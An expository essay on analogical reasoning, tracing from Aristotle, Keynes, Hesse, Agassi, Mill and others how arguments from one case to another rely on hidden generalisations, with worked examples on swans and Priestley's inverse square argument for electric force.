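# Analogy as a hidden generalisation, and why a single precedent can convince

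## What it means to argue from one case to another

To argue from analogy is to draw a conclusion about one thing from what people already know about a similar thing. Scientists and courts argue this way, and philosophers since Aristotle have tried to explain why only some of these arguments deserve belief.

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) recounts how, in 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds for their ability to relieve spasms. The compounds had a chemical structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans confirmed this, showing that meperidine is an effective painkiller.

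Morphine is the *source case*, the known case the argument starts from. Meperidine is the *target case*, the one the conclusion is about. The chemical structure and the curled tail are *shared features*. Pain relief is the *projected feature*, which Schaumann knew morphine had and attributed to meperidine before anyone had tested for it. Two drugs are never exactly alike, so there will also be *known differences*, which a critic of the argument will usually examine first.

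The economist John Maynard Keynes had an older pair of names for the likenesses and the differences. *A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921) defines the "positive analogy" between two objects as the set of things true of both, and the "negative analogy" as the set of things true of one and false of the other. It also separates the total analogy, which only someone with complete knowledge could list, from the known analogy. Anyone who argues from a case has only the known analogy to work with, as Schaumann did when he knew about the tails but not about the pain relief.

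Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, laid these parts out in two columns in a 1966 book on models and analogies. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces Hesse's simplest table, which somebody might draw up who wondered whether there were people on the Moon. With the row labels added, it looks like this:

| | Earth (source case) | Moon (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | spherical | spherical |
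| Known difference | atmosphere | no atmosphere |
| Projected feature | humans | ? |

Hesse called the relations that run across the table *horizontal*. They are likenesses and differences between the two cases, such as the Earth and the Moon both being round. The relations that run down a column are *vertical*. They link the features of a single case, and Hesse took them to be causal in most instances. For example, the Earth's atmosphere is part of the reason humans can live there.

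The vertical relations explain why the argument for people on the Moon is bad. The Moon is round like the Earth, but roundness has almost nothing to do with whether a body has inhabitants. Air has a great deal to do with it, and the Moon has none. So a shared feature helps only if it is linked to the projected feature, and a single difference can defeat the argument if the target lacks the feature that accounted for the projected one in the source case. Hesse's own guidance was similar, though Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, could find no formula in her 1966 book for weighing the likenesses against the differences.

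Without the vertical relations, very little is left of an argument by analogy. In the bare form that Norton quotes from an old logic text, one thing has a property P, a second thing resembles it in having M, and therefore the second thing has P. Galileo saw shadows on the Moon that had the shape and motion of mountain shadows on Earth, and correctly concluded that the Moon has mountains. He also found depressions there that resemble the beds of Earth's seas. An argument of the same form would imply that they contain water, but they are dry. Both arguments reason from the Earth to the Moon in the same way, so their form does not explain why one inference is good and the other bad.

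### Up to a rule and down again

Aristotle's account of these arguments depends on a contrast between deduction and induction. In a deduction, the conclusion "results of necessity" from the premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* quotes him. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates must be mortal. In an induction, the conclusion can be false even if the premises are true. Aristotle, in *Topics*, described induction as "a passage from individuals to universals". For example, the skilled pilot is the best at piloting and the skilled charioteer is the best at driving, so in general the skilled man is the best at his particular task. This conclusion covers trades that nobody has examined, and one of them might be an exception.

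People who argue by induction normally want many cases, and they want the cases to vary. Keynes made the point with an example of David Hume's about eggs. Hume had written that we come to rely on the taste of eggs only after a long run of uniform experiments. Keynes replied that the experiments should not have been so uniform. Hume ought to have tried eggs in town and in the country, in January and in June, and might then have discovered that eggs which look alike can be good or bad. (This is a place where the word "negative" can mislead. Differences *among the eggs already tasted* are negative analogy in Keynes's sense, and they strengthen the generalisation, because they rule out the season or the place as the real cause of the taste. Differences *between the source case and the target case* are negative analogy in Hesse's tables, and there they count against the conclusion.)

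*Single-case induction* infers a general claim from one instance of it. Aristotle put it at the centre of a respectable kind of argument, although it looks like a poor way to learn anything general, since a single instance offers no variety.

An argument from one case to another is called an argument from example, or *paradeigma* in Greek. In *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle illustrates it with the question of whether Athens should go to war with Thebes. Thebes had fought its own neighbour, Phocis, and the war had gone badly for it. Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps.

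1. The Theban war against Phocis was a war against neighbours.
2. That war was an evil to the Thebans.
3. So war against neighbours is an evil.
4. An Athenian war against Thebes would be a war against neighbours.
5. So an Athenian war against Thebes would be an evil.

Steps 1 to 3 generalise from one war to a rule about wars, and steps 3 to 5 apply that rule to a different war. Let $P$ stand for "is a war against neighbours" and $Q$ for "is an evil", and let $S$ and $T$ be the source and target cases. The speaker knows $P(S)$ and $Q(S)$ and infers $\forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow Q(x))$, which means that whatever is $P$ is also $Q$. The speaker then adds $P(T)$ and concludes $Q(T)$.

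The way down, from the general rule to the new case, is a deduction. If war against neighbours is always an evil, and Thebes is a neighbour of Athens, then an Athenian war against Thebes must be an evil. All the risk is in the way up, at step 3, which generalises from one unhappy war to every war of its kind.

Aristotle called this "reasoning from part to part", as opposed to reasoning from part to whole (induction) or from whole to part (deduction). He added that both particulars must fall under the same term, so the argument from Phocis to Athens depends on the shared term "war against neighbours". Kraus (2014), in *Arguments By Analogy (And What We Can Learn About Them From Aristotle)*, likewise reads Aristotle as arguing from case to case by way of a general principle. Kraus also draws attention to step 4, which many modern reconstructions pass over, where someone has to establish that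 the target case falls under the rule. A map is enough to establish this for Athens and Thebes, but in other arguments the two sides may disagree about it.

The history behind the example gives more reason to doubt step 3. Aristotle was probably thinking of the Third Sacred War, which lasted from 356 to 346 BC. Thebes belonged to the alliance that won, but ten years of fighting exhausted nearly everyone, and Philip II of Macedon was able to impose the peace and become the strongest power in Greece. An Athenian could have drawn a different rule from the same war, such as that long wars are an evil when an ambitious outsider is ready to profit from them. That rule doesn't mention neighbours. It would count against some distant wars and might permit a short one with Thebes. Aristotle's speaker chose the rule about neighbours, but the single case didn't require that choice.

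The passage can also be read as a deduction. Aristotle writes that "we must assume that to fight against neighbours is an evil", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the speaker need not have inferred this from the Phocian war. It could be a premise the speaker relied on from the start. The argument then has a *missing generalisation*, an unstated general claim that links the shared features to the projected feature. On this reading, the war with Phocis is one possible support for that claim, and a speaker might have others, such as the trade that neighbours lose when they fight. If step 3 is an inference from one war, a critic should ask whether one war is enough, but if it is a hidden premise, the critic should ask why anyone believes it, and the answer may have little to do with Phocis.

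### Arguing from likeness

Aristotle also described an argument in which nobody states the rule. Much of the *Topics* is a manual for debates in which a questioner tries to draw an unwelcome conclusion from an answerer's admissions. Answerers expect this and refuse premises too close to the conclusion. So Aristotle advised questioners to get some of their admissions "by means of likeness". Such admissions are plausible, he wrote, and "the universal involved is less patent", that is, harder to see.

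Aristotle's example concerns contraries, which are pairs of opposites such as hot and cold. Suppose the answerer accepts that knowledge of one member of a pair is also knowledge of the other. The questioner then asks the answerer to admit that, likewise, the sense that detects hot also detects cold. The answerer agrees because the claim about perception is like the claim about knowledge. The questioner never asks for agreement to a general claim about everything that minds do with contraries. Aristotle says explicitly that this distinguishes the argument from induction, in which the questioner wants the answerer to admit the universal.

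The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the argument from likeness closer to what people now call analogy than the argument from example is, and just what we want when we are unsure about the underlying generalisation. This fairly describes how it feels to argue this way. Schaumann did not need a theory of which molecules relieve pain to guess that meperidine would. But Aristotle says only that nobody *secures* the universal and that it is *less patent*, and his phrase "the universal involved" suggests that there is one. The conclusion may therefore depend on a universal that the answerer has not admitted.

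Aristotle also relied on a general principle in practice when he explained the saltiness of the sea by comparing it to that of sweat. The principle was that whatever grows or is naturally generated leaves behind an earthy residue. The classicist G. E. R. Lloyd observed that Aristotle usually defended an argument from likeness by stating a causal principle, sometimes a vague one, that governed both things compared.

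Aristotle also noticed that there is sometimes no word for the rule, in the chapter on induction that follows the advice about likeness. When no established term covers all the resemblances, people say "in all cases of this sort", and it is "one of the very hardest things" to tell which cases belong. He complained that debaters exploit this difficulty by claiming false likenesses or denying real ones. He recommended coining a word for the whole group, so that both sides would at least be arguing about the same thing.

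### What analogies are for, and what they compare

Analogies are not always offered as evidence. Some only help a listener follow a point that is supported on other grounds. Others suggest where to look. In the nineteenth century, certain physicists thought of atoms as resonating tuning forks, so they searched the light that atoms give off for the pattern of frequencies a vibrating fork would produce. The analogy guided their search, but like any hunch it could be wrong, and quantum theory later explained the light in an entirely different way.

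An analogy offered as evidence must also give some reason to believe the conclusion before anyone has tested it, and how much reason varies widely. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes. Equations of the same form govern both, so within the limits of the idealisation the inference is as good as a demonstration. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, listed what the other planets have in common with the Earth (they orbit the sun, they turn on an axis, several have moons) and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had living creatures too. Darwin thought that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". The line between suggestion and evidence is not always sharp. Schaumann's comparison with morphine led him to the test he ran and also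 gave him some reason to expect it to succeed.

A comparison that only prompts an experiment needs no general claim behind it, because an idea for an experiment can come from anywhere. But if someone offers the comparison as a reason to believe the result before the experiment is run, it is fair to ask what connects the two cases.

The cases can be of very different types. The Earth and the Moon are individual things, and the war with Phocis was an individual event. Morphine and meperidine are kinds, so a conclusion about meperidine covers every dose of it. Even laws of nature can be compared. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley reasoned about an electrically charged hollow sphere, which has no electrical influence inside it. There is likewise no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of uniform density, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Priestley suggested that the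 force between electric charges also follows an inverse square law. A general claim that covered both of his cases would have to be about laws, which is more unusual than a claim about events such as wars.

The type of case also affects what it means to have only one. Morphine is a single source case in Schaumann's argument, but doctors had given it to a great many patients, and nobody doubted that it relieved pain. The war with Phocis is also a single case, but it was one event that happened once.

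The first question is whether an argument from one case to another always contains a general claim, stated or not. Joseph Agassi argued that it does, and others have replied that people can see that two cases are alike without having any rule in mind. The second question is how one case could support the general claim, if there is one. Kraus mentions the inference that philosophers have beards because Socrates was a philosopher and had one, which nobody would accept. Yet a chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of a new compound will rightly expect the next sample to melt at the same temperature. Both arguments rest on one instance, so the difference must come from somewhere else, perhaps from what people already believe about how much compounds and philosophers vary. Such beliefs are called *overhypotheses*.

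## The argument that every analogy contains a generalisation

The philosopher of science Joseph Agassi, in *Analogies as Generalizations* (1964), set out to prove that no one can argue from one case to another without either generalising or showing favouritism. His proof involves three people and is about a page long.

Tom has two properties, $P$ and $Q$, and Dick has $P$. Someone argues that Dick also has $Q$ because he is like Tom in having $P$. Agassi then introduces Harry, who also has $P$, and asks whether the arguer thinks Harry has $Q$ too.

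The simplest answer is that Harry has $Q$ too. Nothing about Harry mattered except that he has $P$, so the arguer would have to give the same answer about anyone else who has $P$. In effect, the arguer has claimed that whatever has $P$ has $Q$.

Or the arguer may accept the conclusion for Dick and reject it for Harry. Agassi dismisses such a claim, which is *ad hoc* because it singles out one case for special treatment without giving a reason.

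If the arguer does have a reason, there must be some property $R$ that Dick has and Harry lacks. If Tom also has $R$, the argument runs to $Q$ from $P$ and $R$ together (or perhaps from $R$ alone), and it covers everyone who has both. If a fourth man has $P$ and $R$, the arguer must either conclude that he has $Q$ too or name a further property $S$, and so on until Tom and Dick have no more properties in common. If Tom lacks $R$, his case doesn't support the conclusion, because the arguer expects $Q$ of Dick on the basis of a property Tom doesn't have. The arguer then has only an unsupported hypothesis about Dick.

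Schaumann's reasoning about morphine follows these steps. Let morphine be Tom, meperidine Dick, and some other compound in the batch Harry. Schaumann had reason to expect more of meperidine than of the others because it made the mice's tails curl, as morphine does. So he was arguing from the chemical structure and the tail-curling effect together, and he would have had to draw the same conclusion about any later compound with both. If he had picked meperidine for its unusually pretty crystals, which morphine lacked, morphine would have played no part in his reasoning.

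An argument that starts from a weaker case also contains a generalisation, provided the shared property $R$ is chosen correctly. Suppose Tom managed to lift a crate. Dick is stronger than Tom, so Dick can lift it too, while Harry is weaker and perhaps can't. "Stronger than Tom" separates Dick from Harry, but it can't be $R$ because Tom is not stronger than himself. $R$ can instead be "at least as strong as Tom". Tom and Dick both have that property, and the generalisation is that anyone who has it can lift the crate.

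The proof doesn't establish how wide the general claim is. An arguer who keeps adding properties could end up with a rule that fits only Tom and Dick. The rule would still be general in form, because it would apply to any other man with those properties, even if no such man exists.

Agassi thought analogies have the same logic as generalisations and are just as legitimate, including when "Tom" and "Dick" stand for kinds of thing or for laws. But he objected to ad hoc analogies, and to people who recommend analogy as an especially reliable method.

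### The next swan

Agassi had first discussed a more familiar inference. Every swan that anyone has seen so far is white, and someone predicts that the next one will be white. Agassi disagreed with the many philosophers who thought this prediction assumed less than the claim that all swans are white, and was therefore safer.

The prediction may rest on the belief that all swans are white, or that all the swans around here are white, which is the same sort of belief about a smaller population. Or the observer may be hoping to meet a white swan by luck, whether half of the unseen swans are white, or a quarter, or only one. Agassi argues that it is the gambler's fallacy to reject all of these and insist that past whiteness makes the next swan likely to be white *whatever* the mix of colours in the world. The gambler's fallacy is the mistake of thinking that a run of results changes the odds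 on an independent throw.

Nobody would take seriously the theory that, because all observed swans are white, the next swan Tom sees will be white and the next swan Dick sees will not. The theory gives Tom's next sighting special importance for no reason. A prediction about "the next swan" has the same fault if the observer has no general belief about swans, because it treats that one swan as more closely related to the observed swans than all the other unseen swans are.

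### Likeness without a name

The English logician Alfred Sidgwick, in *The Process of Argument* (1893), had reached a similar view by asking why people call some inferences analogies. He held that every inference from one fact to another rests on some belief about how things are connected in nature. For example, smoke is a sign of fire only to someone who believes that the two are connected.

For Sidgwick, to see an analogy is to generalise "in a less express and definite form". Suppose one doctor recognises cancer, which doctors in Sidgwick's day thought incurable, and concludes that the patient will die. Another doctor can't name the illness but has seen patients like this before, and reaches the same conclusion just as soundly. In Sidgwick's view, both rely on a resemblance to earlier patients, but only the first has a word for the class. That is why people would say that the first relies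 on a generalisation and the second on an analogy. People coin class-names for likenesses that are close, familiar and well tested, and so keep the word "analogy" for those that are new, doubtful or rare.

Large ship canals were rare, so investors considering shares in the Panama Canal had little to go on except Suez, which Ferdinand de Lesseps had also promoted. Many of them lost their money. Sidgwick suggests that they relied partly on a loose generalisation, that whatever de Lesseps undertakes is likely to succeed. Stated outright, that generalisation looks much weaker than the comparison with Suez did. Most real arguments are also more complicated than Agassi's single step from $P$ to $Q$. Sidgwick thought that such a judgment usually rests on many loose generalisations, and that nobody can identify them with certainty from the wording of the argument.

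When Sidgwick and Agassi say that analogies are generalisations, they could mean at least three things. The arguer may have the general claim in mind. Accepting the conclusion may *commit* the arguer to the general claim, so that it would be inconsistent to accept the conclusion and reject the claim. Or the general claim may be what *justifies* the conclusion. Agassi's proof is about commitment. Asking about Harry shows what else the arguer has to accept, but it does not show what the arguer was thinking or what the evidence was.

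### Reasoning with no rule in mind

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, denied that people usually have the rule in mind. A child who has burnt a finger keeps it away from the next candle without ever having thought of the general rule that fire burns. A village matron, asked about a neighbour's sick child, recommends a remedy because she remembers when her own Lucy was ill. Mill also tells of a Scottish manufacturer who hired an English dyer, famous for his colours, to teach the other workmen. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful, and when his employer wanted him to convert the handfuls into weights, he couldn't do it.

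William Whewell, in *On the Philosophy of Discovery, Chapters Historical and Critical*, replied that such cases are not induction, because induction requires a general proposition that somebody consciously holds. A billiard player who sends the ball off at the right speed without thinking about momentum has a skill. A rope-dancer does not dance by induction, and neither does a dancing dog. A burnt dog and a burnt child both fear the fire, but only the child will some day understand the words "fire will hurt you". Whewell wanted to know how the sciences come about, and he thought that no amount of practical skill would ever produce a science.

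This deals with some of Mill's examples. If the child merely flinches, the child is not arguing from one case to another, so the example does not support Mill. The matron is harder to dismiss because she can state her reason, and it concerns one particular girl. Whewell may refuse to call this induction, but she has still drawn a conclusion from a case without considering a general proposition. So people do not always seem to have the generalisation in mind, although only experiments can establish how often they form one.

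### What else the arguer has to accept

Mill nevertheless granted most of what Agassi would later argue. He wrote that if past cases justify a conclusion about one new case, they justify the same conclusion about every case of the same description. He advised people to state the general conclusion even when they didn't need it, because stating it brings counterexamples to mind.

His example is a Roman under Marcus Aurelius who has got used to good emperors and wrongly concludes that Commodus, the heir, will be a just ruler. If the Roman had asked what general claim his evidence would have to support, he might have thought of "all Roman emperors are just", and then he would have remembered Nero and Domitian, who have the same role here as Harry. To exclude them, he needed a feature that set the recent good emperors apart, and then he had to ask whether Commodus shared it. One candidate was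 adoption. The emperors from Trajan to Marcus Aurelius had all come to power as adopted heirs, whereas Domitian was an emperor's son by birth, as Commodus was. But Nero was an adopted heir too, so the Roman would have had to look for another feature.

The most determined opponent of this view was John Wisdom, a British philosopher who lectured on reasoning at the University of Virginia in 1957. Trudy Govier's *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* describes the lectures in detail. Wisdom held that reasoning from case to case is more basic than deduction or induction, because both need words that already apply to things, and in a disputed case people can show that a word applies only by comparing the case with clear ones. For example, to decide whether a trailer is still a mobile home once its owner has fixed it permanently in place, we compare it with something that certainly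 is a mobile home, noting the likenesses and differences. Wisdom called the belief that such judgments need a general principle behind them "Euclid's disease".

The source case in this kind of reasoning can even be imaginary. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked her readers to suppose that they were hooked up to a violinist who needed the use of their body to stay alive. If they would have no duty to remain attached, she argued, then a woman has no duty to continue an unwanted pregnancy, even if the fetus is a person. A reader can feel sure about the violinist case without being able to state a principle that explains why.

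Wisdom was right about that, but Harry is a problem here too. Suppose a reader accepts Thomson's conclusion and then meets a third case with the same features, in which there plainly *is* a duty. Govier, who defends Wisdom's kind of reasoning, says the reader should look for a further feature of the third case that makes the difference, and conclude that the original comparison depended on both of its cases lacking that feature. This is the same step as Agassi's search for $R$. Govier attributes the pressure to take it to consistency, the requirement to treat relevantly similar cases alike.

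In *Analogies and Missing Premises* (Govier, 1989), Govier accepts that some universal claim must be true if an argument from one case to another is correct, but she denies that the claim is one of the argument's premises. On her reading, Wisdom would not have accepted even that such a claim must be true. But it is hard to see how he could ask people to treat like cases alike and still let them dismiss the third case.

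Botting (2012), in *The Paradox of Analogy*, goes further than Govier. He suspects that an arguer who picks out some features of two cases and ignores the rest must have at least a vague idea of a rule that makes those features relevant. That may be too strong, and Botting grants that people often feel two things are alike without being able to say exactly how. An arguer can be committed to a rule without having even a vague idea of it. The dyer was committed to treating the next vat as he had treated earlier ones like it, though he couldn't have stated the rule.

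### When resemblance comes in degrees

Agassi's three men either have a property or lack it, but real cases resemble each other to varying degrees. Suppose that Dick resembles Tom closely and Harry resembles Tom only somewhat. The arguer can then be fairly confident that Dick has $Q$ and less confident that Harry does. The difference in resemblance is a reason to treat the two men differently, and it requires no rule that everything with $P$ has $Q$. Mill described analogy in much this way elsewhere in his book. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable.

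The arguer still needs the general claim that closer cases have closer outcomes. If $s(x)$ measures how closely $x$ resembles Tom, the arguer is assuming that, for any $x$, the probability of $Q(x)$ rises with $s(x)$. If a new person, Harry, resembles Tom exactly as closely as Dick does, the arguer again faces Agassi's choice and must either give Harry the same chance of having $Q$ or find some reason not to.

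Overall structural similarity can be a poor guide to a drug's effects. Naloxone, which ambulance crews give to people who have overdosed on opioids, is much closer to morphine in structure than the painkiller meperidine is, but it blocks morphine's effects. A chemist who relied on overall similarity to find a painkiller would have chosen naloxone over meperidine. To do better, the chemist has to give some similarities more weight than others, and those weights express beliefs about which features of molecules generally matter to pain relief.

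Gamboa (2008), in *In Defense of Analogical Reasoning*, uses animal experiments against a later version of Agassi's argument. Toxicologists give male rats graded doses of a chemical to find out whether it might harm men's fertility. If Agassi were right, Gamboa says, they would have to put rats and men into a single class, mammals, and infer that the chemical affects the same percentage of the class as of the sample. But toxicologists know a great deal about how the two species differ. Laboratory animals can lose 90 to 99 per cent of their sperm count and remain fertile, while men are not very fertile to begin with. So the toxicologists adjust their results using extrapolation factors, which are ratios between the dose that harms the animal and the dose that does the same harm to a person. They decide which doses are equivalent by looking at body weight, body surface or calorie needs.

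Gamboa is right that a flat rule about mammals would misdescribe this work. But an extrapolation factor is itself a general claim. It covers men whom nobody has tested, and toxicologists would have little use for one that held only for a single rat and a single man. Gamboa calls the thinking behind these factors "general principles". The example does show that the generalisation can be about how an outcome *changes* between the source and the target.

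### Whether the generalisation supports the conclusion

Mill's main argument was that a general statement adds no evidence beyond the particular cases that support it. His example was the Duke of Wellington, who was still alive when Mill wrote, though everyone was sure he would die. The textbook proof is that all men are mortal and the Duke is a man, but nobody can be certain that all men are mortal while still in doubt about the Duke. Mill thought the real evidence was that John, Thomas and everybody else in earlier generations had died. He compared the general statement to an entry in a notebook, which people consult to remember what they concluded but which isn't how they came to know it. Renford Bambrough, a follower of Wisdom, made the related complaint that a rule covering the disputed case already includes a verdict on it, so the rule can't be the fundamental reason for that verdict.

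Stephen Barker, who was in Wisdom's audience in Virginia, added a point that Govier quotes. The conclusion that Dick has $Q$ is more probable than the generalisation "everything with $P$ has $Q$", since any one of countless other people could falsify the generalisation and Dick might still have $Q$. If the argument goes through the generalisation, though, its conclusion seems to be no more probable than that.

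A small calculation supports Barker. Suppose an observer of a flock of ten swans starts by treating every possible number of white ones, from none to ten, as equally likely. The observer picks a swan at random and it is white. The probability that the next one is white is now $2/3$, but the probability that all ten are white is only $2/11$, or about 18 per cent. The observer should therefore expect the next swan to be white but doubt that all ten are.

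Agassi had claimed that analogies are never more certain than generalisations, and Barker's point counts against that. It does less damage to the argument about Harry. Each of the nine unseen swans has the same probability of being white, so the observer can't expect whiteness of one and refuse to expect it of another. With $W(x)$ for "$x$ is white" and $E$ for the evidence, the difference is between

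$$\Pr(W(x)\mid E)=\tfrac{2}{3}\ \text{ for each unseen } x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(\forall x\,W(x)\mid E)=\tfrac{2}{11}.$$

The observer is committed to the claim on the left, which is general but much weaker than the belief that every swan is white. Mill's remark that evidence good enough for one prediction must be good enough for a general theorem needs the same correction.

The $2/3$ also depends on the probabilities the observer started with, which an appendix to Agassi's paper helps explain. Suppose the observer had instead given equal probability to every complete assignment of colours to the ten swans. If we count only white and not white, there are $2^{10}=1024$ assignments. A white first swan leaves 512, and the second swan is white in 256 of them. The probability that the next swan is white is therefore still $1/2$, so the observer has learned nothing about it from the first.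 The earlier starting point gave the all-white flock a probability of $1/11$ instead of $1/1024$, which amounts to a belief that swans in a flock tend to match.

Agassi considers the extreme belief that all swans have the same colour, with each of $n$ colours equally likely. Seeing one white swan then raises the probability that the next is white from $1/n$ to 1. Following Karl Popper, he insists that any such starting belief is a hypothesis about swans that observation can refute. Seeing a white swan and a green one would refute this one.

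Mill and Barker were right that the prediction about the next swan does not get its support from "all swans are white". The first swan supports both claims, but only for an observer who already believes something general about how much swans vary. The more uniform the observer takes swans to be, the stronger the evidence a single swan provides. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, by Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn, formalises a similar idea, in which confidence in the conclusion depends directly on confidence in a background hypothesis that links the shared properties to the new one. Wisdom would presumably have asked where such a background belief comes from, and the likely answer is other flocks and other birds.

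## When the things compared are laws

Agassi argued that every analogy either generalises or favours some cases over others. His example involved three men, but he meant the argument to cover more than individuals. He observed that in scientific writing the places of "Tom" and "Dick" are usually taken by universal names, which stand for whole kinds of thing. Whatever people know about a kind is already a generalisation, so an argument from one kind to another needs a higher-level generalisation that covers several others at once.

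Agassi's example is a textbook author who explains that element x has isotopes (varieties whose atoms differ in weight) and that its atomic weight is not a whole number. The author then suggests, by analogy, that element y has isotopes too, because its atomic weight isn't a whole number either. (Agassi wrote "atomic number", but atomic numbers are always whole.) Chlorine could be x. Its atomic weight is about 35.5 because ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing close to 35 units and close to 37. Copper, at about 63.5, could be y.

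The missing generalisation is that any single atom weighs close to a whole number of units, so a weight well away from a whole number must be an average over different atoms. Agassi called this a modern variant of Prout's 1815 hypothesis that every atomic weight is a multiple of hydrogen's. Agassi expected the textbook author to state it soon afterwards. He said that most authors start with protons and neutrons and come to the elements later, so their readers can learn about copper without the comparison to chlorine.

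### One law is one instance

A law states what many particular facts have in common, and a higher law does the same for several laws. The logician Carveth Read (1914), in *Logic*, called the step from laws to a higher law "subsumption". Bodies near the Earth fall towards it, and the Earth and the other planets tend to fall towards the sun. The wider law that all matter gravitates covers both of these laws, as well as the tides. It even covers the rising of a cork in water, since the cork has weight too and rises only because water is denser.

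In an analogy between laws, the missing generalisation is a law about laws. Suppose someone argues that electric force weakens with the square of the distance because gravity does. Let $\Phi$ stand for the features the two forces share and $\Psi$ for "weakens with the square of the distance". The general claim is

$$\forall F\,(\Phi(F)\rightarrow\Psi(F)),$$

where $F$ ranges over forces, not over planets or falling stones. Astronomers have checked the law of gravitation against many thousands of observations, and these make it more certain that gravity has $\Psi$. But gravity is one force, so it is one instance of the claim about forces, and no number of further planets will turn it into two.

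Analogies between laws usually rest on a single precedent, because there are few laws of any one type and science tends to reduce their number. In 1660 someone might have counted falling stones and orbiting planets as two precedents, but Newton's theory later explained both with the same inverse square law. Kepler's three laws of planetary motion don't add further precedents, because they follow from that law too.

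A single law also lacks the variety that Keynes wanted in Hume's eggs. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, always attracts, is proportional to mass and passes through every barrier. Someone who knows the law of only one force can't compare forces to learn which of these features go together.

Agassi held that a higher-level generalisation "cannot be more reliable, or less open to objection" than the lower-level ones it rests on. There is a simple argument for this. If every force with the features $\Phi$ follows an inverse square law, and gravity has those features, then gravity follows one too. The higher claim $H$ can't be true unless the lower claim $L$ is, so $\Pr(H)\le\Pr(L)$. (The limit applies only when the higher claim settles what the lower law is. The vaguer claim that certain forces all follow the same law, whatever it may be, can be better supported than any particular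 version of that law.)

### Priestley's cup

Joseph Priestley first published his argument about electric force in 1767, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates it to 1769, the year of the second edition of his *The history and present state of electricity, with original experiments*. His evidence came from a metal cup rather than a hollow sphere. According to Revolutionary Players' *Electricity in Warrington*, on 21 December 1766 Priestley followed Benjamin Franklin's instructions and confirmed that he could take electricity from the outside of the charged cup but not from the inside. He suggested that electrical attraction was therefore "subject to the same laws with that of gravitation", because a body inside a hollow Earth would not be drawn to one side more than another.

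Agassi's test works well here, with gravity as Tom, electricity as Dick and magnetism as Harry. If electricity follows an inverse square law merely because, like gravity, it acts across a distance, then magnetism should follow one too. But Newton had judged from rough observations that magnetism weakens more nearly with the cube of the distance than the square. So the arguer needs another feature that gravity and electricity share. Priestley's was the absence of force inside a hollow body.

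Newton had proved that gravity has this feature. Take a thin spherical shell with matter spread evenly over it. Suppose that every bit of matter attracts along the straight line to the body it acts on, that the attraction weakens with the square of the distance, and that separate attractions simply add up. Then the shell exerts no net force on a body anywhere inside it. *Newton's superb theorem* (2012) sets out the proof. From any point inside, draw a very narrow double cone that cuts the shell in two small patches, at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$. The cone meets the shell at the same angle at both ends, so the patches have areas $\alpha r_1^2$ and $\alpha r_2^2$, with the same $\alpha$. The farther patch is larger by exactly the factor by which its attraction is weaker. With $\sigma$ as the amount of matter per unit area, the two pulls are in proportion to

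$$\frac{\sigma\alpha r_1^2}{r_1^2}=\sigma\alpha=\frac{\sigma\alpha r_2^2}{r_2^2}.$$

They are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and double cones in every direction account for the whole shell.

This theorem starts from the inverse square law and arrives at the absence of force. Priestley had observed the absence of force and wanted the law, so he needed the converse. Falconer (2016), in *No actual measurement ... was required*, explains when the converse holds. Write the potential energy between two unit charges at distance $r$ as $g(r)/r$, where $g$ is an unknown smooth function. For a shell of radius $a$ with charge $\sigma$ per unit area, the potential at distance $p$ from the centre is

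$$V(p)=\frac{2\pi\sigma a}{p}\int_{a-p}^{a+p} g(r)\,dr .$$

No force inside means that $V(p)$ is the same for every $p<a$. Multiplying by $p$ and differentiating twice then gives

$$g'(a+p)=g'(a-p).$$

So $g'$ has equal values at equal distances on either side of $a$. We can conclude nothing more from a single shell, since a law with $g'(r)=(r-a)^2$ would also give no force inside it. But if shells of *every* radius have no force inside, $g'$ must be the same at any two distances, because some shell has their midpoint as its radius. Then $g'$ is constant, so the potential is $C+C'/r$ and the force is proportional to $1/r^2$.

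The general result has two versions. Both concern a force in ordinary three-dimensional space that acts along the line between two bodies and depends only on the distance between them, with the forces from several bodies adding together.

- If uniform spherical shells of every radius exert no force inside, the force follows an inverse square law.
- If the force is already known to vary as some power of the distance, one shell of one radius is enough.

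These conditions matter. *A note on Gurzadyan's theorem* (Carimalo, 2026) shows that the corresponding force in $n$ dimensions varies as $1/r^{n-1}$, so in four dimensions it would be an inverse cube. Carimalo also considers another property of gravity, that a uniform shell attracts bodies *outside* it as if all its matter were at the centre. A force that grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring, does too. If Priestley had chosen this property as his shared feature, even perfect measurements would have left two laws possible.

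Priestley did not meet the conditions. His cup was open at the top, and charge can move about on metal, unlike the matter of a planet, as several critics pointed out in the 1780s. By then Henry Cavendish had done a better experiment, which he never published. In 1772 and 1773 he placed a metal globe inside a closed metal sphere, connected the two and charged them. He found no charge on the globe, and concluded that the exponent could differ from 2 by no more than about 1/50. A century later James Clerk Maxwell and his student Donald MacAlister reduced the margin to 1/21,600.

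The finished argument has three premises: electric force meets the theorem's conditions, there is no electric force inside the shell, and the theorem is true. None of them is about gravity. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity's exponent might be 2.00000016, which would have explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. If Hall had been right, anyone who had copied the electric law from gravity would have got a slightly wrong exponent, but the argument from the shell would have been unaffected.

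Gravity did help Cavendish earlier, when he assumed that electric force varied as *some* power of the distance. Falconer reports that, according to two of his biographers, he found the example of gravitation so compelling that he considered nothing else. The philosopher Jon Dorling thought the assumption should have looked implausible then, since many electricians believed that charged bodies were surrounded by atmospheres of electric fluid. Cavendish could have done without the assumption if he had tested shells of every size.

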